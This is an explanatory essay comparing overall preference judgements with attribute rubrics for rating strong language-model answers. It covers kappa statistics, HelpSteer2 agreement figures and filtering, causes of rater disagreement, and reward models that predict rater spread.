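# Attribute rubrics versus overall preferences for judging strong AI answers

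## The ways of judging an answer and how agreement is measured

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to judge which outputs are good. The quickest method is to show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Many projects want more detail, so they ask for separate scores for correctness, verbosity and other qualities, for marks on faulty sentences, or for yes/no checks against a list of requirements. Any written scheme that splits quality into parts like this is a rubric. Advocates expect rubrics to bring closer agreement between raters and better training data. Both would be most useful when the answers are already strong, meaning that all of them are acceptable and the rater has to rank degrees of quality. Sceptics reply that a rubric only moves the disagreement elsewhere instead of reducing it.

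The judgements matter because they are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Hired raters first write good answers, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them. Raters then rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict which output a rater would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the original model (the "policy") to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work, so the reward model reflected the preferences of a small group.

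The mathematics of the middle step shows why agreement matters. Suppose a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Only the gap between the scores enters, so the reward model gets no direct information about why the rater preferred one answer, and two raters who pick opposite winners pull the same gap in opposite directions. Scores for separate qualities suit a different design. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a reward model to output five numbers per answer, one for each quality, and to minimise the squared distance between those numbers and the raters'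 scores.

### One prompt, judged four ways

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset from Nvidia with about 10,000 prompts and two rated answers to each. In one example from its rater guidelines, the prompt gives a short paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental and asks whether the paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both are right, and hardly anyone would reject either.

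The table shows these two answers judged in four formats. The attribute ratings come from the guidelines, and the other three rows illustrate what a rater might enter.

| Format | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Slightly better | |
| Attribute ratings (0 to 4) | Helpfulness 4, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 0, verbosity 0 | Helpfulness 3, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 1, verbosity 2 |
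| Error spans | Nothing marked | Nothing marked, or the whole sentence marked "ignores the requested format" |
| Checklist | Gives the right verdict: yes. Replies with "yes" or "no" as asked: yes | Gives the right verdict: yes. Replies with "yes" or "no" as asked: no |

An overall preference is a single choice of the better answer, sometimes with a strength attached. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such choices for the HelpSteer2 prompts by asking raters whether Response 1 or Response 2 was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal ratings, though raters could declare both answers invalid. Raters comparing two strong answers therefore had to choose one, however small the difference.

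An attribute rating is a score for one named quality. The HelpSteer2 scales run from 0 to 4, with a written description of every point. High scores on verbosity and complexity don't indicate a better answer. A verbosity of 4 means a particularly long or wordy answer, and complexity measures where the vocabulary falls between a child's and an expert's. In the song example, the answers all get the top score for correctness and coherence, so helpfulness is the only measure of merit on which they differ. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so this format still includes an overall judgement, which determines the result in this example.

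An error span is a stretch of text that a rater marks as containing a named kind of error. Error spans give very precise feedback about flawed answers, but two answers without errors tie, and the raters then agree perfectly without having ranked them. A checklist is a set of yes/no criteria written for one task. It separates the two answers only if its author included the item about the requested format. If the list ended at "gives the right verdict", the two answers would tie.

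*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses three terms from educational testing. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions independently, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no question, so the judge decides "whether" rather than "how much". Chen, Han and colleagues treat the holistic kind as a forerunner and count only the other two as rubrics in the full sense.

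Some studies use both formats. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters for an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes/no labels, such as whether the output made things up or broke a constraint in the instruction. HelpSteer2 raters gave a correctness score and ticked boxes for missing or incorrect information. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters scored both answers on every attribute before they chose a winner, so any comparison of the two formats on that data should account for the rubric's possible influence on the overall preferences.

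### Percentage agreement and kappa

Agreement is how often, or how closely, raters' judgements of the same item match. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summaries, reports 72%.

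These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people choosing at random would agree on half of all two-way comparisons. Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four outputs, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. Agreement of 60% would be respectable there but poor in a two-way choice.

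Cohen's kappa corrects for the floor. Write $p_o$ for the observed share of matching judgements and $p_e$ for the share expected if each rater kept to his or her own rate of using each label but applied the labels at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

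Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Both pick the left answer on 40 pairs, both pick the right answer on another 40, and they disagree on the remaining 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80 pairs, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each rater chose left 50 times and right 50 times. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would pick left with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would pick right with the same probability, so $p_e = 0.50$. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. If InstructGPT's labels were also evenly split, its 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45.

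Kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split, as well as on how often raters agree. Scale AI, the data-labelling company that also supplied the HelpSteer2 raters, gives an example in which two reviewers agree on 70% of 50 papers. With accepts and rejects fairly balanced, kappa is 0.405. If ten of the papers that both accepted become papers that both rejected, agreement stays at 70% but kappa drops to 0.219, because raters who use one label much more than the other agree more often by chance. Ratings of strong answers are prone to this imbalance because strong answers tend to get the same high scores.

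Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, which is harsh on graded scales, where a 3 against a 4 is a smaller dispute than a 0 against a 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_{q} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A one-step mismatch has a weight of 1 and a four-step mismatch has a weight of 16. Wang and colleagues chose this measure for HelpSteer2 because the scores are ordered. They used a two-rater statistic because the project had about 1,000 raters, so the same people seldom scored the same set of answers.

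### Why the figures cannot be read against each other

Two raters might each score 100 answers from 0 to 4, using every score 20 times, and give the same score to 60 answers while differing by one point on the other 40. Their percentage agreement is 60%. Plain kappa is 0.50, because chance would produce 20% agreement. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.90, because the average squared difference between their scores is 0.4, compared with 4 expected by chance.

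The choice of weights also changes kappa on real data. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) describe two experts who classed 33 fetal heart traces as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 69.7% of the traces, with a plain kappa of 0.55 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77. Linear weighting, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to their distance on the scale, gave 0.66. But quadratic weighting does not always give a higher figure than plain kappa. In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recalculated the agreement between a radiologist and a reference standard and got 0.22 for plain kappa and 0.18 for the quadratic version. Several of the mismatches in those data were between opposite ends of the scale.

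A kappa on preference strength can give too little weight to disagreement about which answer is better, which is the information a reward model needs. If one rater finds the left answer slightly better and the other finds the right answer slightly better, their choices are close together on the strength scale. The penalty is therefore no larger than for two raters who pick the same winner but differ over whether it is slightly or much better.

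Quadratic-weighted kappa can be high for a whole batch even when raters agree only by chance on the pairs of strong answers. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs. On 40 lopsided pairs, both call the same answer "much better", the left one half of the time and the right one the other half. On the other 60, the answers are equally strong, and each rater says "slightly better" and tosses a coin to pick the side. They should agree on the winner in about 70 pairs, which gives a plain kappa of 0.40. Quadratic-weighted kappa, with the strengths numbered from −3 to 3, is about 0.86.

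Filtering also raises measured agreement. On the raw HelpSteer2-Preference data, Wang and colleagues found a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three differed too much, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average of zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. They compare this with 0.791 for helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 and call the agreement on preferences stronger. That seems a weak basis for ranking the two formats, because the scales and filters differ and the preference filter removed the pairs where raters could not settle on a winner.

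Raters' habits can also affect measured agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor dataset, has weighted kappas above 0.8 in every subset, but one vendor's raters chose "slightly better" more often than another's, possibly because of how each vendor trains its staff. Kappa depends on how widely the judgements are spread, so a more cautious group of raters could get a different kappa even if they picked the same winner just as often.

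Agreement figures are safest to compare within one study, on the same answers, with the same statistic and the same filtering. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the distribution of the ratings, at least one plain measure, such as percentage agreement, and at least one chance-corrected measure. They also advise against the customary labels ("moderate", "substantial"), which people apply regardless of the coefficient used.

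### The argument for decomposition and its rival

The case for splitting quality into parts rests on four premises.

1. Raters disagree about whole answers because "better" is undefined. One has accuracy in mind and another has tone.
2. Raters agree more when the questions are narrow.
3. The narrow judgements combine into an overall verdict that the raters share.
4. That verdict is also more accurate, so that a reward model trained on it ranks answers more correctly.

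The OpenAI paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* acknowledges that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially for pairs of similar outputs. A missing definition of "better" is only one possible cause. Raters may know what they mean by "better" and still want different things, in which case a definition specifies which preference to report without bringing their preferences any closer.

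The reasoning for the second premise comes from Chen and colleagues, who hold that a good rubric divides quality into independent criteria that different evaluators can check separately and reproducibly. In the song example, "Does the reply consist of yes or no?" plainly meets that standard, but "Is it helpful?" does not obviously meet it. How far the second premise holds probably depends on how much of what matters in an answer can be checked with questions like the first.

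The third premise requires more than the second because someone has to decide each attribute's weight, meaning how much it counts toward the overall verdict. Raters could agree on every attribute and still disagree about the weights.

The fourth claim is about validity, which is whether a judgement tracks the quality it is meant to measure. As Scale AI points out, raters can agree and still be wrong, and where no true rating exists the idea of validity loses much of its meaning. Wang and colleagues do offer a mechanism that supports the premise. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained only on preferences can mistake length for quality, whereas a model that has to predict verbosity separately can learn to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues go further and write that splitting instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms scalar reward models", which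 give an answer a single score. That is a strong claim from a survey written to make the case for rubrics, and it needs checking against individual experiments.

On the rival view, raters may well agree more on narrow questions, but not much follows from this because the disagreement has moved into the choice of attributes and their weights. Two raters could both enter the scores from the guidelines for the song question, and so agree perfectly on all five attributes, yet prefer different answers. One thinks that a person who asks for yes or no wants a single word, and prefers "No". The other finds a one-word reply curt and prefers the full sentence. The same verbosity scores, 0 and 2, count in favour of the short answer for one rater and the long answer for the other.

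When two raters give the same attribute scores but disagree about which answer is better, a developer can end the dispute by fixing the weights in advance. The raters' verdicts will then match because a formula computes them from the same scores. Whether this is progress depends on where the weights came from. Weights that reflect what the people asking the questions want give the raters a sounder, shared definition of "better" to replace their private ones. If the weights reflect only the developer's taste, the raters still differ, but the measured agreement no longer shows it.

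## Why raters disagree about two good answers

Raters can choose opposite winners for at least four reasons, and asking them a clearer question helps more with some of these than with others. The case for rubrics begins with the claim that raters disagree because nobody has defined "better" for them. If so, a clearer question should bring their judgements closer together.

- One answer contains an error that only one of the raters noticed.
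- The prompt is ambiguous, and each rater prefers the answer that fits their own reading of it.
- The raters have different tastes. They understand the prompt in the same way, but one of them wants more detail than the other.
- One of the raters was careless and chose without reading properly.

To tell these apart, researchers need each rater's judgement, which public preference datasets used to leave out. Some had only one rater per pair, and others merged several judgements into one label before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; presented at ICML 2025) worked with the creators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to publish the individual judgements, and studied the pairs on which raters disagreed.

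### How often raters split

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four raters from a pool of 189 on the crowdwork site Prolific compared each pair. A rater could call either answer slightly or significantly better, or call them tied. HelpSteer2's raters scored the helpfulness of each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the samples that the public version of HelpSteer2 omits because of high disagreement, for a total of about 12,000 pairs.

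"Diverging Preferences" calls a pair of answers "diverging" if the raters disagreed about which was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Agreement between raters' preferences, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. The 0.791 quoted earlier for HelpSteer2 is for scores of single answers after filtering. A preference calculated from two scores contains the rater's errors on both.

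The percentages alone don't rule out carelessness. Suppose one answer in every pair really is better and each rater independently picks the worse one 10% of the time. Four raters would be unanimous on only 66% of pairs, and three raters on 73%. Occasional mistakes can therefore split a large share of pairs, and that share grows with the number of raters.

The low kappa is harder to explain this way. If raters make a two-way choice, the labels are evenly split, and each rater picks the wrong answer at random with probability $e$, the expected kappa is

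$$\kappa = (1-2e)^2$$

If each rater carelessly chose the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, kappa would be 0.64. For kappa to fall to MultiPref's 0.268, each rater would have to choose wrongly on about 24% of pairs. The calculation is rough because MultiPref also has ties and strengths of preference, but it suggests that carelessness is only part of the explanation.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

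| Cause | What the raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
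| Safety | Whether the request calls for a refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the system should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether helping is better than refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Which faulty answer is worse, or whether there is a fault | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" and a minority from rater errors. Their result counts against the standard practice in reward-model training of treating dissenting labels as noise.

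I would be a little more cautious about the table because each column is based on 50 pairs, so 14% is seven pairs and 24% is twelve.

The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations, and the three people who read the pairs agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The list of causes doesn't include carelessness. If a rater clicked at random on the necklace pair, a researcher looking for a cause would see one long answer and one short one and probably write "verbosity". Answers often differ in length even when raters agree, so the verbosity count would be more informative next to the same count for pairs the raters agreed on.

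### What a clearer question can remove

A separate rubric question about correctness would make raters look for errors, but they also need the knowledge or tools to check. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt is a request for an efficient algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One answer names Pollard's rho algorithm and the other names the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither is a method for finding generators, but a rater without the mathematics could easily miss that in one answer or both.

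*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, sorted human-labelled pairs into objective and subjective ones and tested which labelling methods reproduced the original labels. Language models with human guidance and similar labelled examples to consult matched 93% of the objective labels and 84% of the subjective ones. People without a language model to check facts did worse, particularly on objective pairs.

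Raters may also disagree more when answers are long, as strong answers to hard prompts often are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people and models sorted texts into categories. Text length was the only one of six features with a statistically significant link to disagreement among the human coders.

A clearer question also reduces disagreement about ambiguous prompts. One HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. A rubric can specify which reading to assume, and raters will agree, but they will agree on the worse answer if the rubric's author guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

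Taste is the hardest of the four causes to address with a rubric, because raters can give the same verbosity scores and still prefer different lengths, as in the song example. A more precise question, such as "Which would suit someone who wants a quick recommendation?", gets them to agree only because it asks them to report somebody else's taste.

A rubric can only contain standards that somebody can write down, and even experts may struggle to put their own into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The experts described their scoring criteria in a questionnaire, and the researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria to basic background information made the imitation less accurate for seven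 of the nine experts and more accurate for one. This is weak evidence about expertise in general, because the editing technique was designed for facts and the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring.

Carelessness mostly calls for other remedies, such as training, better pay or more raters per pair. Asking the same person twice can help distinguish it from taste, since careless raters contradict themselves as well as each other. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an excess agreement of 0.239 between a reader's two judgements of a document and 0.040 between two different readers, a gap that stable personal taste would produce.

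Some disagreement that looks like carelessness comes from the answers. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on training reward models, notes that users will disagree when a prompt has several correct answers or when the two answers are paraphrases of each other. A rater who has to choose between paraphrases can only guess. A tie option would remove the disagreement over paraphrases without any rubric.

*RMB*, a benchmark for reward models (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), gave raters something close to a partial rubric. For each prompt, student raters saw "key features" of a good answer, up to five from GPT-4 and another five from Claude 3 Opus. Each student chose the five that seemed most important, then picked the better of two answers, with no ties allowed. The students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, which concerns whether an answer avoids dangerous or hurtful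 content. If the labels are evenly split, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.40 and 0.72.

The helpfulness figure is close to the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues found among InstructGPT's raters, even though the students had a list of features. This fits the rival view, because each student was free to decide which features counted. But it isn't a proper test, since Zhou and colleagues had no comparison group without the list. The higher figure for harmlessness could mean that people share a clearer standard of harm, or that one answer in those pairs was more obviously worse.

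### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested what reward models learn from split judgements. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The standard design, Bradley-Terry, uses the preference formula given earlier to predict the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. That probability should be about 0.5 when raters are evenly divided.

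A model trained on the majority's choices in MultiPref was about as confident on pairs where raters diverged as on pairs where they agreed, with average confidence of 0.798 and 0.786. On pairs where some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the average was 0.820. Training on every individual label made the model less confident overall, but the averages for agreed and diverging pairs were still almost the same, at 0.669 and 0.663.

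A single score per answer has a built-in limit here. If everybody finds two answers equally good, the gap between their scores should be zero. If half the raters love one answer and half love the other, the gap should also be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each answer, so that the difference between two rewards has its own distribution:

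$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for a rater judging two similar answers similarly. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only about 20% will call a tie and about 45% will significantly prefer one answer, split evenly between the two.

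These models picked the raters' preferred answer about as often as the standard ones, with an accuracy of 0.664 against 0.663 on MultiPref, but they were better at detecting pairs that divided raters. AUROC measures this as the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above an agreed one, where 0.5 is guessing. On MultiPref, the standard model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the new design scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the whole spread of raters' scores reached 0.648, against 0.482. Even with these higher scores, the detectors will still misjudge many pairs.

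Language models used as judges have the same problem. When told to compare two answers, one such judge named a winner on 73.8% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and on 73.1% of the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also used their detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's model judge preferred the compliant answer every time. A developer who chose to have its model refuse such requests would lose points, even though people disagree about whether to refuse them.

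### How uniformly good answers lower kappa

When all the answers are good, they differ less, so raters rely more on taste and guesswork and agree less. Kappa can also fall simply because the labels become lopsided, as in Scale AI's example, and this affects ratings more than forced choices.

In the worked example earlier, 80% agreement gave a kappa of 0.60 because the labels were evenly split. Now suppose that two raters label 100 strong answers "good" or "bad", again agree on 80, and both say "good" 90% of the time. By chance they would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, so

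$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx -0.11$$

Kappa is negative because each rater rejects ten answers and the two never reject the same one. This correctly reflects that their ratings contain no shared information about which answers are bad. But the result depends on very few answers. If five of each rater's ten rejections had been the same answers, agreement would be 90% and kappa would rise to 0.44.

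*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, used three language models as judges. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of individual items, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 because about 90% of items passed, so chance alone would produce 85% agreement. The judges still ranked the 14 tested models almost identically.

Forced choices between two answers largely avoid this problem. If the order of the answers is random, each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement stays near 50% however good the answers are. Comparing the two formats by kappa on strong answers therefore favors forced choices.

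### Experts judging recent models

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), experienced people from 44 occupations compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed 70.8% of the time, no more often than the contractors who rated short answers for InstructGPT, even though experts who take their time should make fewer slips and miss fewer errors than crowdworkers.

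The GDPval figure allows for ties. A grader's verdict $H$ is 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

over pairs of graders, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance, on the grounds that kappa applies less directly to ordered scores. Weighted kappa exists for this kind of data, however, and it would have helped with one of their findings.

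Graders agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win. This is consistent with agreement falling as answers improve, but the agreement formula exaggerates the effect. If graders prefer the human's work 85% of the time, the model's 10% of the time and call a tie otherwise, random choices in those proportions would score about 78%. When the two sides win equally often and ties are rare, random choices score about 50%.

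In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Two careful experts could notice both strengths and still disagree about which matters more.

Experts have not agreed more closely in studies of newer models. *BankerToolBench* (2026) had 21 investment bankers rate work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When one banker gave one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts who ranked AI-written research reports agreed 55% of the time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, pairs of experts judged whether points raised in reviews of scientific papers were significant. Their agreement was 0.44 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure less sensitive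 than kappa to lopsided labels.

Narrower questions can produce very different agreement rates. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, applied GDPval's formula to pass/fail verdicts on individual criteria, and its human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. Its tasks and raters also differed from GDPval's, so the question format can't be credited with the whole difference. Narrow questions don't guarantee agreement either. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts only had to decide whether an answer stated a particular claim, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.48.

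## Scoring attributes separately

In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 project, the same people scored five attributes of each answer and then chose the better of two answers. They agreed about as well on correctness as on overall helpfulness, and less well on the other three attributes. If raters agreed more on narrow questions, their scores for correctness or verbosity should have matched more closely than their scores for overall quality.

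### Where the five attributes came from

Nvidia first used these scales in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The team argued that preference datasets don't specify what makes one answer more helpful than another, so a reward model may learn to favor long answers over good ones. While working with Open Assistant, a dataset in which volunteers scored quality, creativity and humor, they had noticed answers that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy. They added scales for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity to capture these faults, and kept a fifth for overall helpfulness.

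They chose correctness and coherence because users need both to trust an answer. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that people prefer longer answers. They rejected creativity and humor as general measures because a joke that helps a story would hurt a business letter. In the Open Assistant data, creativity correlated only weakly with quality (0.34) and humor slightly negatively (−0.10), where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

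The 2023 project had about 200 contractors. Each answer had one rater, who scored it without comparing it to other answers. Wang and colleagues preferred this to pairwise comparisons because it is cheaper. Four answers to a prompt need four sets of scores but six pairwise comparisons, and the difference grows with the number of answers.

HelpSteer2 used more rating work to get better data. At least three raters scored each answer, and each rater scored both answers to a prompt in turn. According to Wang and colleagues, scoring both answers made the scores better calibrated, since a rater who thinks one answer is much better will give it a much higher score. The attribute scores are therefore partly comparisons. If the first three helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, so roughly one in five must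 have needed the extra two.

### Agreement on each attribute

Wang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

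Helpfulness is the overall rating, so its figure is the baseline for the other four attributes. Correctness never exceeds it by more than 0.009. Coherence, complexity and verbosity are well below it at every stage, even though judging how wordy an answer is sounds easier than judging how good it is.

The low figures are partly an effect of kappa, which falls when most answers get similar scores. For quadratic-weighted kappa, the average squared gap between two raters is roughly

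$$2\sigma^2(1-\kappa)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual raters' scores. HelpSteer2's published scores are averages over several raters and have a standard deviation of 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence. After a correction for the averaging, the formula puts two raters a little under one point apart on all five scales.

In raw points, raters were about as close on helpfulness as on coherence. A one-point gap matters less on helpfulness, where the answers differ widely, than on coherence, where the average score is 3.64 out of 4 and most answers differ by less than a point. Narrow questions did not bring the raters noticeably closer by either measure.

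Coherence became less correlated with helpfulness once nearly every answer was coherent. In the 2023 data, which came from a single, weaker model, coherence averaged 3.30 and its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63. In HelpSteer2, where the answers were better, the correlation fell to 0.50. The same could happen to correctness as models improve. Correctness averaged only 2.96 in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27, so many answers contained mistakes or omissions. Its kappa of 0.793 therefore mostly reflects how well raters agree on which answers are faulty, which is easier than agreeing on how to rank answers that are all sound.

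### How much of the rise came from selection

The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 over the project, probably in part because the rubric became clearer. Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, explained to raters how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the instructions are unclear.

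Over the same period, however, the project began to remove disagreement from the data. When a sample had more than three raters, Wang and colleagues kept only the three who agreed most. Scale AI also removed raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. The published figures combine the effects of these changes and the clearer instructions, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rise to 0.706. The further rise to 0.791 came entirely from dropping samples on which the remaining raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

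Suppose the first three raters give an answer 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. The scores are too far apart, so two more raters join and give it 1 and 4. The three closest scores are 3, 4 and 4, so the answer enters the dataset as one that raters agree is good, even though two of the five thought it was close to useless.

Keeping only the three closest ratings can make raters seem to agree when they don't. If five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always pick the same answer, so the three closest raters agree on every pair. Each side still wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 1. In HelpSteer2 the effect is much weaker, because most samples had only three raters and the scale has five points, but it is strongest on the disputed samples, which got extra raters.

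Dropping outliers makes sense if they are mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, inspected early annotations for their next dataset and thought that a lone dissenter, such as one rater who finds an answer "slightly helpful" when four find it "perfectly helpful", was usually wrong. Their reward models trained on the HelpSteer2 preferences give this some support. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they kept the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the three that agreed most closely. But the benchmark designates a winner for every pair, so it doesn't measure whether a model can recognize pairs that divide people.

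### The same raters choosing a winner

Before filtering, the raters' preferences between the two answers had a kappa of 0.489, close to the 0.465 for the first helpfulness scores. Filtering raised kappa to 0.843 for preferences and 0.791 for helpfulness. Both filters drop samples in which the closest three judgements are more than two points apart. But this rule is stricter for preferences, which run from −3 to 3 and can differ by six points, than for helpfulness scores, which can differ by at most four.

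Wang and colleagues then raised kappa to 0.878 by removing the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. This removed every pair on which the three raters disagreed about the winner. No rater could enter zero, so two raters who chose different winners were at least two points apart. The earlier filter allowed a gap of at most two points, so the only remaining splits were between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other. With three raters, such a split averages one third of a point, which rounds to zero.

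Agreement on the winner in the final data is 100% by construction, and only the strength of the preference can still vary. Even random strengths would give a high kappa here. Suppose raters always pick the same winner but choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" by rolling a die, and each side wins half the time. The expected squared gap between two raters is 4/3, the gap expected by chance is 28/3, and

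$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{4/3}{28/3} \approx 0.86$$

The reported 0.878 is hardly higher. It is very weak evidence of whether raters can agree on the better of two good answers, because the filters had already removed the 2,007 of the 9,125 pairs on which some raters slightly preferred one answer and others slightly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues, who restored discarded judgements, found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences calculated from the helpfulness scores.

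The overall preferences used as a baseline also reflect a rubric. Under the guidelines, raters first consider which answer follows the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and each criterion outweighs the ones below it. If two answers tie on everything else, raters should choose the shorter one. Some of the raters' agreement may therefore come from following the same order of priorities.

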